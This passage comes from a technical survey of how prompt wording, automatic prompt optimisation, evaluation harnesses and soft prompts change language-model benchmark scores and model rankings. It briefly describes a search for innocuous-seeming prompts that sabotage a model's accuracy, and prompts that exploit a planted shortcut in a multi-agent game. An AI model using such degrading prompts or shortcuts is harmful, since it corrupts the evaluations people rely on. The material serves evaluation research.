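| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (using another model without revealing private data) | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
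| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

Automatic search sometimes chose prompts that scored lower than the original. TextGrad lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME-2025. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 lowered the score on three of the six tasks, including a fall from 27.3 to 20.0 on AIME-2025, or about two of the test's 30 problems. GEPA improved the score on every task with both models, but a variant that also merges successful prompts cut Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. The original prompt was in the pool throughout, but this does not prevent such losses, because the search can overestimate how well a worse prompt performs.

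The starting prompts were also very simple. One HotpotQA prompt was a single sentence asking for a query based on the question and a summary. GEPA replaced it with a prompt that included examples and an instruction to make the query look for the missing facts. A person who spent an hour on the prompt might have written something similar. The results therefore show that search beats a minimal prompt, but not that it beats careful human work.

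A search on one model can produce prompts that help another. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and used the resulting prompts unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, a larger gain than MIPROv2 or TextGrad produced by searching on that model directly. About half of the gain came from HotpotQA, and the two mathematics tests improved by only 3.3 and 1.1 points. An evaluator who can make only a few calls to a closed model could still try prompts found by searching on an open one.

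The same researchers ran GEPA in reverse, looking for prompts that lowered the score without contradicting the task or leaving out necessary information. One such prompt, which added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction, reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

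A prompt found by search can also supply knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for an AMD chip, and the search's feedback could include relevant sections of technical manuals, looked up using error messages. A single prompt from GEPA raised the code's average use of the chip's vector units from 4.25% to 26.85%. If such a prompt contains facts from the manuals, part of the gain comes from teaching rather than elicitation.

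### Searching over vectors without gradients

Black-Box Tuning, the gradient-free search of Sun and colleagues, looks for a soft prompt instead of a text prompt. If z is the list of 500 numbers that it searches, p₀ the starting prompt and A the fixed random matrix, the model receives:

p = p₀ + Az

Suppose, for example, that z had only two numbers, 1 and −2, and the row of A for one of the numbers in the prompt was (0.3, 0.1). That number would change by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.1. Every number in the prompt has its own row of A, so each entry of z moves the whole prompt in one random direction. Searching only 500 directions can work because models often need little adjustment to do a new task. In earlier research, training a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

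In Sun and colleagues' tests, 100 directions were often too few to include a good prompt, while 1,000 could lead to prompts that generalised poorly. The best number was 200 for film reviews and 500 for news topics.

Results also varied by task. On SST-2, Black-Box Tuning reached 89.6%, compared with 68.2% for gradient-based prompt tuning and 85.4% for full fine-tuning. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, it reached only 87.8%, compared with 98.0% for full fine-tuning. On RTE, it scored 52.6%, close to guessing, without a pre-trained starting point and 77.6% with one. Gradient-based tuning from the same starting point scored 77.1%, so the starting point mattered far more on RTE than the search method.

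Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits a small training set and that their search finds better prompts because it explores more widely. But the search takes a lot of computation. Each of its 8,000 calls scores all the training examples, so the model must process 256,000 inputs for a two-class task with 32 examples. The main tests used the comparatively small RoBERTa, so it is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. *CBP-Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that applying black-box optimisation directly to large language models often gives poor results on certain tasks.

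Limited access is another obstacle. In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues described commodity interfaces as accepting and returning only text. Individual providers may differ.

One way around this is to search over vectors in a different model. *CBP-Tuning* describes InstructZero, which tunes a soft prompt for an open model so that it writes better text instructions for the closed one. The closed model only needs to accept text.

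Another approach trains a separate model to do part of the work. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses a statistical approximation of the large model's outputs to train a smaller proxy. It reports that average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 86.9%, with 1.38% of the API calls that an earlier method needed. Because the system includes a trained proxy, its score does not show what the frozen model can do alone.

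### Choosing a prompt with few examples

Any search that picks the highest-scoring prompt tends to overestimate that prompt's accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator scores each one on 30 examples. The standard error of each score is about 8 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30)). If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 85% on average. In practice, prompts often fail on the same examples, which makes the overestimate smaller.

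This is selection bias, and it is the reason for a separate test set. Examples that were not used to write or choose the prompt give a fair estimate of its accuracy. In the invented example above, the search used the four selection examples to choose prompt D, so D's average of 0.75 on those examples is probably too high. If the evaluator changes the search after seeing the test score and then tests again, the test examples also influence the choice, and the new score is no longer a fair estimate.

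Comparing methods by their training scores can favour the one that does worse on new examples, as it did on the iris task. MIPRO's prompts averaged 98.4% on the training examples and 88.6% on the test examples, while the simpler search over demonstrations averaged 95.2% in training and 94.1% on the test.

A small selection set can also lead to a poor choice of prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that many few-shot studies had used large validation sets to choose their prompts, so their results depended on far more labelled data than the training sets suggested. Their main experiment tested prompt selection without this extra data. It used nine models, from a GPT-2 variant with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts and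 only five labelled examples.

One of their two selection methods was cross-validation, which leaves out one example, puts the other four in the prompt as demonstrations, and measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the missing one. It repeats this for each example and chooses the prompt with the best result. The second method adds the examples one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each new one.

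Both methods barely beat a random choice:

- On average, they closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, and their prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best.
- For most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time.
- There was about a 27% chance that selection would lower accuracy by around 13 points compared with the average prompt.
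- For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help, although Perez and colleagues tried this only on the smaller models. They seem to have picked the best prompts using the same test scores they reported. If so, selection bias inflated those scores, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 5 to 7 points. The bias does not affect the comparison with average prompts.

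Perez and colleagues found a similar problem with training settings. ADAPET is a few-shot method that trains a model's weights, and its developers had chosen its settings using validation data. When Perez and colleagues chose two of these settings using only the 32 training examples, performance fell by 2 to 10% across eight tasks. On average, settings chosen this way did slightly worse than settings picked at random.

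These experiments used older models and a fixed list of prompts, so their numbers may not apply to GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts have a smaller gap between validation and test scores than prompts from earlier methods. But GEPA also uses much more data than five examples. With Qwen3 8B, it ran the system between 1,839 and 7,051 times per task and used most of those runs to score prompts on the selection set.

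### A skill or a shortcut

A separate test set does not reveal that a prompt exploits a misleading pattern in the training examples if the test examples contain the same pattern, because the prompt will do well on both. Malenfant (2026) deliberately created such a pattern in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

His experiment is a text game for two agents that use the same model. Each agent chooses from several options whose values it can see, but one option is secretly unsafe. The correct choice is the most valuable safe option. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe, and it must give up part of its own reward to do so. It can then post a warning. The game tests whether agents will give up reward to get information that helps the other agent, pass it on and use it.

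In the games used for the search, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. The instructions did not mention this, but GEPA could discover it by comparing scores across games. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised the rate at which both agents chose correctly from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Three separate searches found the same rule, which was to avoid the most valuable option and take the next one.

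Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the pattern in two ways. In one version, an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe. In the other, the least valuable option was always unsafe. The table gives the percentage of games in which both agents chose correctly.

| Model and prompt | Original pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, original prompt | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
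| Muse Spark 1.1, three GEPA prompts | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, original prompt | 77.8 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one GEPA prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, two other GEPA prompts | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |

All three prompts for Claude came from the same search method and scored 100% on the original games. With one prompt, the agents always paid for the information and still succeeded when the pattern changed. With the other two, they almost never paid and failed as badly as Muse Spark. A record of how often the agents paid could therefore distinguish between prompts that had identical scores on the original games.

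The original prompts' scores of 100% in the reversed games are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because an agent can succeed there by taking the most valuable option. Claude did so while paying for information only 0.3% of the time. Muse Spark's score of 89.1% in the games without a pattern is better evidence, because its agents paid for information at 86.7% of opportunities.

The effect was unclear for Qwen3-4B. Its GEPA prompts led to success in only about 16% of games under all three patterns, and results varied too much between prompts to show whether the prompts relied on the shortcut. The perfect pattern was also artificial, so the study shows that a search can find a shortcut but not how often this happens on ordinary tests.

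Malenfant proposes a remedy called CREDIT, which changes the examples and scores that guide the search. It creates sets of games in which everything the agents can see is identical but the unsafe options differ. No rule based only on the visible values can solve every game in a set, and CREDIT scores each prompt by its worst result in the set. It also rewards buying information only when this leads to a better outcome than not buying it. With Muse Spark and Claude, all the resulting prompts scored 100% under all three patterns. Smaller open models still made many mistakes when passing on or using the information.

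This remedy works only if the evaluator can change the correct answer without changing what the model sees. That is possible in a game with hidden information, but not with an ordinary mathematics question, where the visible text determines the answer. For such questions, the evaluator has to suspect a particular shortcut and write new questions on which that shortcut fails.

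## Benchmark studies: one evaluator-chosen prompt or one fitted to each model

Public benchmarks usually test every model with the same evaluator-chosen prompt, which makes scores easy to compare, but the wording may suit some models better than others. Evaluators can instead fit a prompt to each model, by hand or with an automatic search. Studies from 2024 to 2026 found that this choice can change both the models' scores and their ranking. Some of the largest gains came from simple changes, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning or to give its answer in the format the scoring program expected.

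### When each comparison is fair

Giving every model the same prompt is a fair test if users will type ordinary requests and won't adjust them to the model. It also prevents a developer from gaining an advantage by spending more time on the prompt. HELM, a widely used benchmarking framework from Stanford University, uses simple, generic prompts to encourage the development of models that work without "model-specific incantations".

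A prompt fitted to each model shows how well the model can do when someone has worked out how to ask it. This matters to a company that will choose one model for one task and then improve the prompt. It also matters to a safety evaluator, because a determined user won't stop at the first wording that fails. A fair comparison gives each model a similar amount of prompt search and a final test on questions not used in that search. Otherwise, the scores partly measure how much effort went into each prompt.

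In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) use the term "model-centric" for evaluations that give every model the same prompt and "application-centric" for those that fit a prompt to each model. They point out that different models can work best with different prompt formats. Claude models, for example, tend to do well with prompts that use XML tags to separate their parts. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore still favour some of them.

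### Hundreds of wordings for one task

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how much the choice of a shared prompt matters. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed versions a human annotator judged incorrect. This left about 240 wordings for each of ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 for each of 15 harder reasoning tasks. They tested up to 16 open models with every wording, using 100 examples each time.

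On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. In one reasoning task, T0++ came first with one wording and ninth with another. These pairs are extremes from a very large number, so chance probably contributed. Agreement across all the wordings is a better guide, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 for the harder ones. The prompts for the harder tasks also included an example of the answer format, which may be one reason the rankings agreed more.

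Every wording favoured some models over others. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average accuracy of one version of Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to summarise a model's scores across many wordings:

maximum = score with the best wording

average = mean score over all wordings

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

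In a rhyming task, for example, Falcon 7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of only 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would have a combined score of 0.57. Falcon is still the better choice for a developer who will put one fixed instruction in front of every input, while the other model is better if users write their own instructions.

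The maximum is prone to selection bias, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen wording on new examples.

They also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The benchmark's own instruction beat the estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases but often fell well short of the best wording. With the best wording, text-davinci-002 exceeded 90% accuracy on eight of the ten simple tasks. A score from a benchmark's official prompt can therefore greatly understate what a model can do, even when that prompt is better than a typical wording.

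Rigid marking can exaggerate the differences between prompts and also make model rankings less consistent across them. *Flaw or Artifact?* compares how four open models rank under 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average correlation between rankings was 0.30 when the marking program used the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.92 when a second language model marked the written answers.

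On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates, and the answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. A model's average score can therefore stay stable while many of its individual answers change. This matters if an evaluator cares more about a few particular questions than about the average.

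### Asking for reasoning steps

The models in Mizrahi's study date from 2023 or earlier. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six newer models on seven HELM benchmarks covering mathematics, science and medicine. They compared five prompting methods:

- **HELM baseline:** the benchmark's instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
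- **Plain template:** the same instruction in the standard layout of DSPy, a programming framework for prompts.
- **Step-by-step:** the plain template with a request to reason before answering.
- **BFRS:** the step-by-step prompt with up to three solved examples, chosen by random search.
- **MIPROv2:** the step-by-step prompt with an optimised instruction and up to three solved examples.

The two searches used training and validation questions that were separate from the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

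| Model | HELM baseline | Plain template | Step-by-step | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

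The best method for each model beat the HELM baseline by 6 points on average. Almost all of this gain came from asking the models to reason step by step. The mean over all models rose from 61.4% with the plain template to 66.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 66.3% with the two optimisers. The optimisers added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

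A further comparison supports this explanation. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, Aali and colleagues removed the request for reasoning from the optimised prompts but kept their instructions and examples. Averaged over three prompts of each kind, Qwen3 4B scored 8.7% without the request and 21.7% with it, and GPT-4o scored 19.9% without it and 26.8% with it.

These results weaken the case for fitting a prompt to each model. Choosing the best of the five methods for each model and benchmark raises scores by only about one point, on average, over the common step-by-step prompt. Selection bias probably inflates even this gain, since the choice uses the test scores. A common prompt can apparently provide most of the benefit of fitted prompts if it lets the models reason.

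Some differences were larger than the average. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with the step-by-step prompt and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Optimisation could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with MIPROv2, compared with 68.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 64.7% with the HELM baseline. The search had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for this benchmark, far fewer than the 200 examples MIPROv2 is meant to use in DSPy.

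### Which changes in rank are reliable

When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the HELM baseline, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. Neither lead is secure, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely with the best prompts (78.2% to 83.0% for Claude and 75.3% to 81.5% for o3 Mini) and even more with the baseline.

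Claude's lead looks somewhat stronger when both models get the same kind of prompt. It was 3.5 points with the step-by-step prompt and 4.5 points with MIPROv2. o3 Mini did best with the plain template, which did not ask it to reason.

Another reversal, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, is firmer. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored 81.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0%. With the best prompts, GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%, and the confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points with the baseline prompt but trailed by 0.6 points with the best prompts. The lead clearly disappeared, but it is unclear which model is better with the best prompts.

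Fitted prompts don't always bring models closer together. On GPQA, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling test questions. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so they cannot show how much the results would change if a repeat search found a different prompt.

### Rankings before and after prompt optimisation

Sadjoli and colleagues, from Stanford and the software company SAP, optimised prompts separately for each of five models released in 2024, which they call A to E because of confidentiality rules. They used eight datasets, three public and five based on SAP's business applications. For every dataset, they used TextGrad to rewrite the instructions, with GPT-4o suggesting the changes.

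They measured the change in rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models before and after optimisation. Without ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / number of pairs

A tau of 1 means that no pair changed order, and −1 means that every pair did. Five models form ten pairs, so the tau of 0.40 for EDDE, a dataset about extracting information from delivery notes, means that seven pairs kept their order and three swapped ((7 − 3)/10 = 0.40). The average tau over all eight datasets was 0.23, or roughly four swapped pairs out of ten.

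The largest change was on a dataset where the model acts as a consultant and answers questions about company products. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original prompt | Rank | Optimised prompt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.2 | 2 | 70.3 | 2 |
| B | 59.8 | 5 | 69.9 | 3 |
| C | 68.2 | 1 | 64.9 | 5 |
| D | 61.2 | 3 | 66.9 | 4 |
| E | 60.5 | 4 | 71.3 | 1 |

Model C fell from first to last, behind the four other models. E also passed A and D, and B passed D. In total, seven of the ten pairs changed order, so tau is −0.40.

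A company that relied on the original prompt would have chosen C, which did worst after optimisation. But the test had only 74 questions, so the standard error of a single score could be as large as 5.5 points, and the top three models after optimisation were within 1.4 points of each other. GPT-4o both suggested changes to the prompts and marked the answers, so the search may have favoured prompts whose answers GPT-4o happens to rate highly.

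Tau also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, model A scored 66.4% with the original prompt and the other four scored between 95.0% and 97.4%. Optimisation raised A to 96.8%, and all five models then scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. The large gap disappeared and the near-ties changed order, which produced a tau of −0.11. The important result for someone choosing a model is that A caught up.

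Closely matched models would change places on a new sample of questions even if the prompts stayed the same. Sadjoli and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or repeat the optimisation, so it is unclear how much the average tau of 0.23 reflects fitted prompts rather than chance. Another problem is that one dataset, on turning requests into structured database queries, has only 56 examples, and the researchers tested on all of them after using 47 for training.

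The large gains are more convincing than the average tau. On EDDE, model B's score rose from 24.6 to 73.1. In the example Sadjoli and colleagues show, B left fields empty with the original common prompt and filled them in with the optimised one. B could evidently do much of the task already, but its score with the common prompt did not show this.

Some of the gains came from how the answers were marked. On GSM8K, model D, which has eight billion weights, rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and moved from joint third place to first. The marking program took the last whole number in each response as the answer. In one problem, D correctly calculated that 91 trees were left but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The optimised prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end. The new score is a better measure of D's mathematics, but an evaluator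 could have fixed the problem for all five models by improving the marking.

Optimised prompts sometimes lowered scores. In a second experiment, Sadjoli and colleagues used MIPRO to choose both instructions and solved examples for the public datasets. Model A scored 97.4% on OpenbookQA with a prompt containing random examples, but only 85.4% with the MIPRO prompt. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, model E did much worse because the MIPRO prompt did not make clear that the solved questions were only examples. E answered all of them before the real question, and the marking program read only its first answer.

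A ranking with fitted prompts therefore compares combinations of a model, an optimiser and a marking program. Model E may have dropped in the ranking because the search found poor prompts for it. Sadjoli and colleagues used only two optimisation methods, and GPT-4o guided both. They tested no reasoning models, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the models are anonymous.

### Prompt wording and context management

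In tasks with many steps, an evaluator also has to decide what the model can still see at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this can matter. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

A program called a harness connects the model to each game. It sends the current state, receives the model's action and selects which parts of the history to include in the next request. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed.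 It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories, which is called compaction.

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
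|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once instead of averaging several runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The gap between the harnesses is much too consistent to be chance. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best result with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

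OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect two months earlier for another of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

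OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's account. The two settings change what information reaches the model, so rewording the instruction could not restore reasoning that the harness had discarded. An evaluator who optimises the wording but overlooks these settings could therefore miss most of what a model can do.

ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things and reports their results separately. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the foundation believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

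Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol was still very large, but the reported gap also included the effect of the harness.

A harness can also be fitted too closely to a test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This supports ARC Prize's aim of measuring the model rather than the human work behind a specialised system. The objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products.

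### Are reasoning models less sensitive to prompts?

Reasoning models already work through intermediate steps, so a prompt that asks for them should add little. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model that Aali and colleagues tested, fit this expectation. Its average score was between 72.7% and 73.2% with every method except the HELM baseline. But prompt layout could still matter. On GPQA, moving HELM's instruction into the plain template raised o3 Mini's score from 57.6% to 66.6%.

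Two other small tests found little effect of wording:

- *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that five versions of a general instruction changed accuracy on mathematics problems only modestly. The model had 1.5 billion weights and further training in mathematical reasoning.
- *ReasonIF* (2025) compares two prompts that ask a model to follow a formatting rule while it reasons. It reports no significant difference in how well the model complied.

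*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger test, which measures choices instead of accuracy. It compares 262 original prompts with paraphrases, asking models whether they would attend first to a living being or to an object. Four models at their lowest reasoning setting showed no statistically reliable change. The paper limits this conclusion to the kind of rewriting it tested.

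There is also evidence that reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to paraphrasing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that use images and a written instruction to score a robot's performance. Turning on reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash, a large Qwen3 model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction, but made GPT-5.1 less sensitive. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. By contrast, *RoParQ* (2025), which tests paraphrased questions, found that larger models were typically more consistent, though not completely so.

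The difference may come from the tasks. The wording of the general instruction does not change the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a score for a robot's performance depends on how the model interprets the instruction. None of these studies measured a current frontier reasoning model's accuracy across hundreds of wordings, as Mizrahi and colleagues did with older models. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect wording to matter less for questions with definite answers, but it does not justify relying on a single prompt. On long tasks, reasoning models also depend on whether the harness keeps or discards their earlier reasoning, a setting that older models did not have.

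## Measurement studies that use soft prompts to test models

An evaluator can train a soft prompt instead of writing a prompt by hand, and treat the result as a measurement. If a very short prompt or a little training is enough to produce a behaviour, the model may already have been close to producing it. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023), an early example of this kind of testing, tuned soft prompts to measure social bias in language models. The paper argues that this removes the human bias of handwritten prompts. People still choose the training examples, but the paper reports that the measured biases were generally consistent across tuning datasets.

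### Prompt length as a distance

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) proposed using the length of a soft prompt to measure how accessible a behaviour is. The proposal builds on Lester and colleagues' observation that larger models tended to need fewer vectors. If one vector is enough, the model produces the behaviour readily, but if it takes hundreds, an ordinary user is unlikely to bring out the behaviour by accident. Nordby chose soft prompts over LoRA because LoRA changes the network's internal operation and may add an ability that the original model lacked.

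The proposal has two measures. Conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a threshold. Conditional saturation is the point where more vectors stop helping:

conditional distance = smallest n with L(n) ≤ T

conditional saturation = smallest n with L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

L(n) is the model's loss on the task with a trained soft prompt of n vectors, T is the threshold, and ε is the smallest improvement that the evaluator considers meaningful. The paper's formula for saturation subtracts the losses in the opposite order, so even a large improvement would count as saturation. The version here matches Nordby's explanation. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%.

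In practice, L(n) is the loss of whichever prompt the training found. A measured conditional distance is therefore an upper bound, since better training might reach the threshold with fewer vectors. Nordby mostly reports saturation because the tasks had no obvious threshold.

The experiments used one consumer graphics card and three small models from the open Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights (70m, 160m and 410m below). Nordby usually tried prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors and compared them with no prompt.

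Ordinary next-token prediction served as a check, because the models had already trained on it heavily and no prompt should help much. On text from the models' own training data, a soft prompt of 64 vectors left the 70m model's loss at 3.41 and raised the 410m model's from 2.64 to 2.66. A clear improvement would have suggested that the model was predicting less well than it could.

### The repetition task and training noise

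In the repetition task, the model has to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. When the string was a single token, one vector cut the loss from 19.1 to 1.81 for the 70m model and from 19.8 to 0.158 for the 410m model, and four vectors brought it almost to zero for all three models.

The results for a string of five tokens were less orderly. The table gives the loss for each prompt length.

| Vectors | 70m model | 160m model | 410m model |
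|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 5.22 | 3.39 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.579 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.0087 | 0.0236 |

To find the conditional distance, an evaluator picks a threshold and reads down each column to the first loss that meets it. With a threshold of 1.0, the 70m and 160m models need 16 vectors, while the 410m model misses the threshold at 16 (1.40) and meets it only at 64. Other thresholds give a different picture:

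| Loss threshold | 70m model | 160m model | 410m model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The largest model is closest to the behaviour at the two loosest thresholds, furthest from it at 1.0, and level with the others at 0.5.

The result at 1.0 is probably due to training noise. Nordby also tested a nine-token string that contained the five-token one. With 16 vectors, the 410m model's loss was 0.557 on the longer string and 1.40 on the shorter one, and it is hard to see why the shorter string would be harder to repeat. Nordby reports that training was unstable on this task, with sudden jumps and setbacks in the loss, and thinks better settings and more computation would very likely have made the five-token results consistent with the rest.

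The choice of lengths adds more uncertainty. A result of 64 means that 16 vectors were too few and 64 were enough, so the true figure could be as low as 17. The 70m model's loss at 16 vectors rounds to 1.00, and a tiny difference could have moved its result from 16 to 64 as well.

An evaluator could reduce both problems by testing more lengths and training several prompts of each length from different starting values. Keeping the prompt with the lowest loss on held-out data makes sense here, because the aim is to find the shortest prompt that works. In *Soft prompts for evaluation*, a post about the paper, Nordby says limited computing power ruled out testing several prompts in this way.

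### Lower loss without the ability

Results on three harder tasks show that a soft prompt can greatly reduce the loss without getting the model to do the task. The table gives Nordby's losses for the 160m model.

| Vectors | Token skipping | Pathfinding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.673 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 9.41 | 0.593 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 8.51 | 0.611 | 1.01 |
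| 1,024 | not tested | not tested | 0.910 |

In the token-skipping task, the model predicts the token eight positions ahead instead of the next one. With the 410m model, one vector cut the loss from 12.3 to 7.48, but 64 vectors only lowered it to 7.10. Nordby takes these diminishing returns as a sign that the larger model needs fewer vectors to specify the task. But at a loss of 7.10, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of less than 0.1%. A uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so most of the smaller models' results are close to blind guessing. Nordby suggests that the prompts may just push the models towards common tokens. Early saturation can therefore mean that prompts soon stop helping with a task the model cannot do.

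In the pathfinding task, the model must list the moves from one point to another on a small grid with obstacles. A one-vector prompt cut the 70m model's loss from 4.00 to 1.15, but the moves in a sample output had little to do with the board. The prompt had mainly taught the model the format of the answer. With 64 vectors, the 410m model solved one sample board perfectly but wrongly called another unsolvable.

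For the 160m and 410m models, the pathfinding loss was slightly higher with 64 vectors than with 16. A longer prompt should rarely do worse, since training could in principle make the extra vectors almost irrelevant. Nordby thinks training may have stopped too early, because most of the larger models' losses were still falling.

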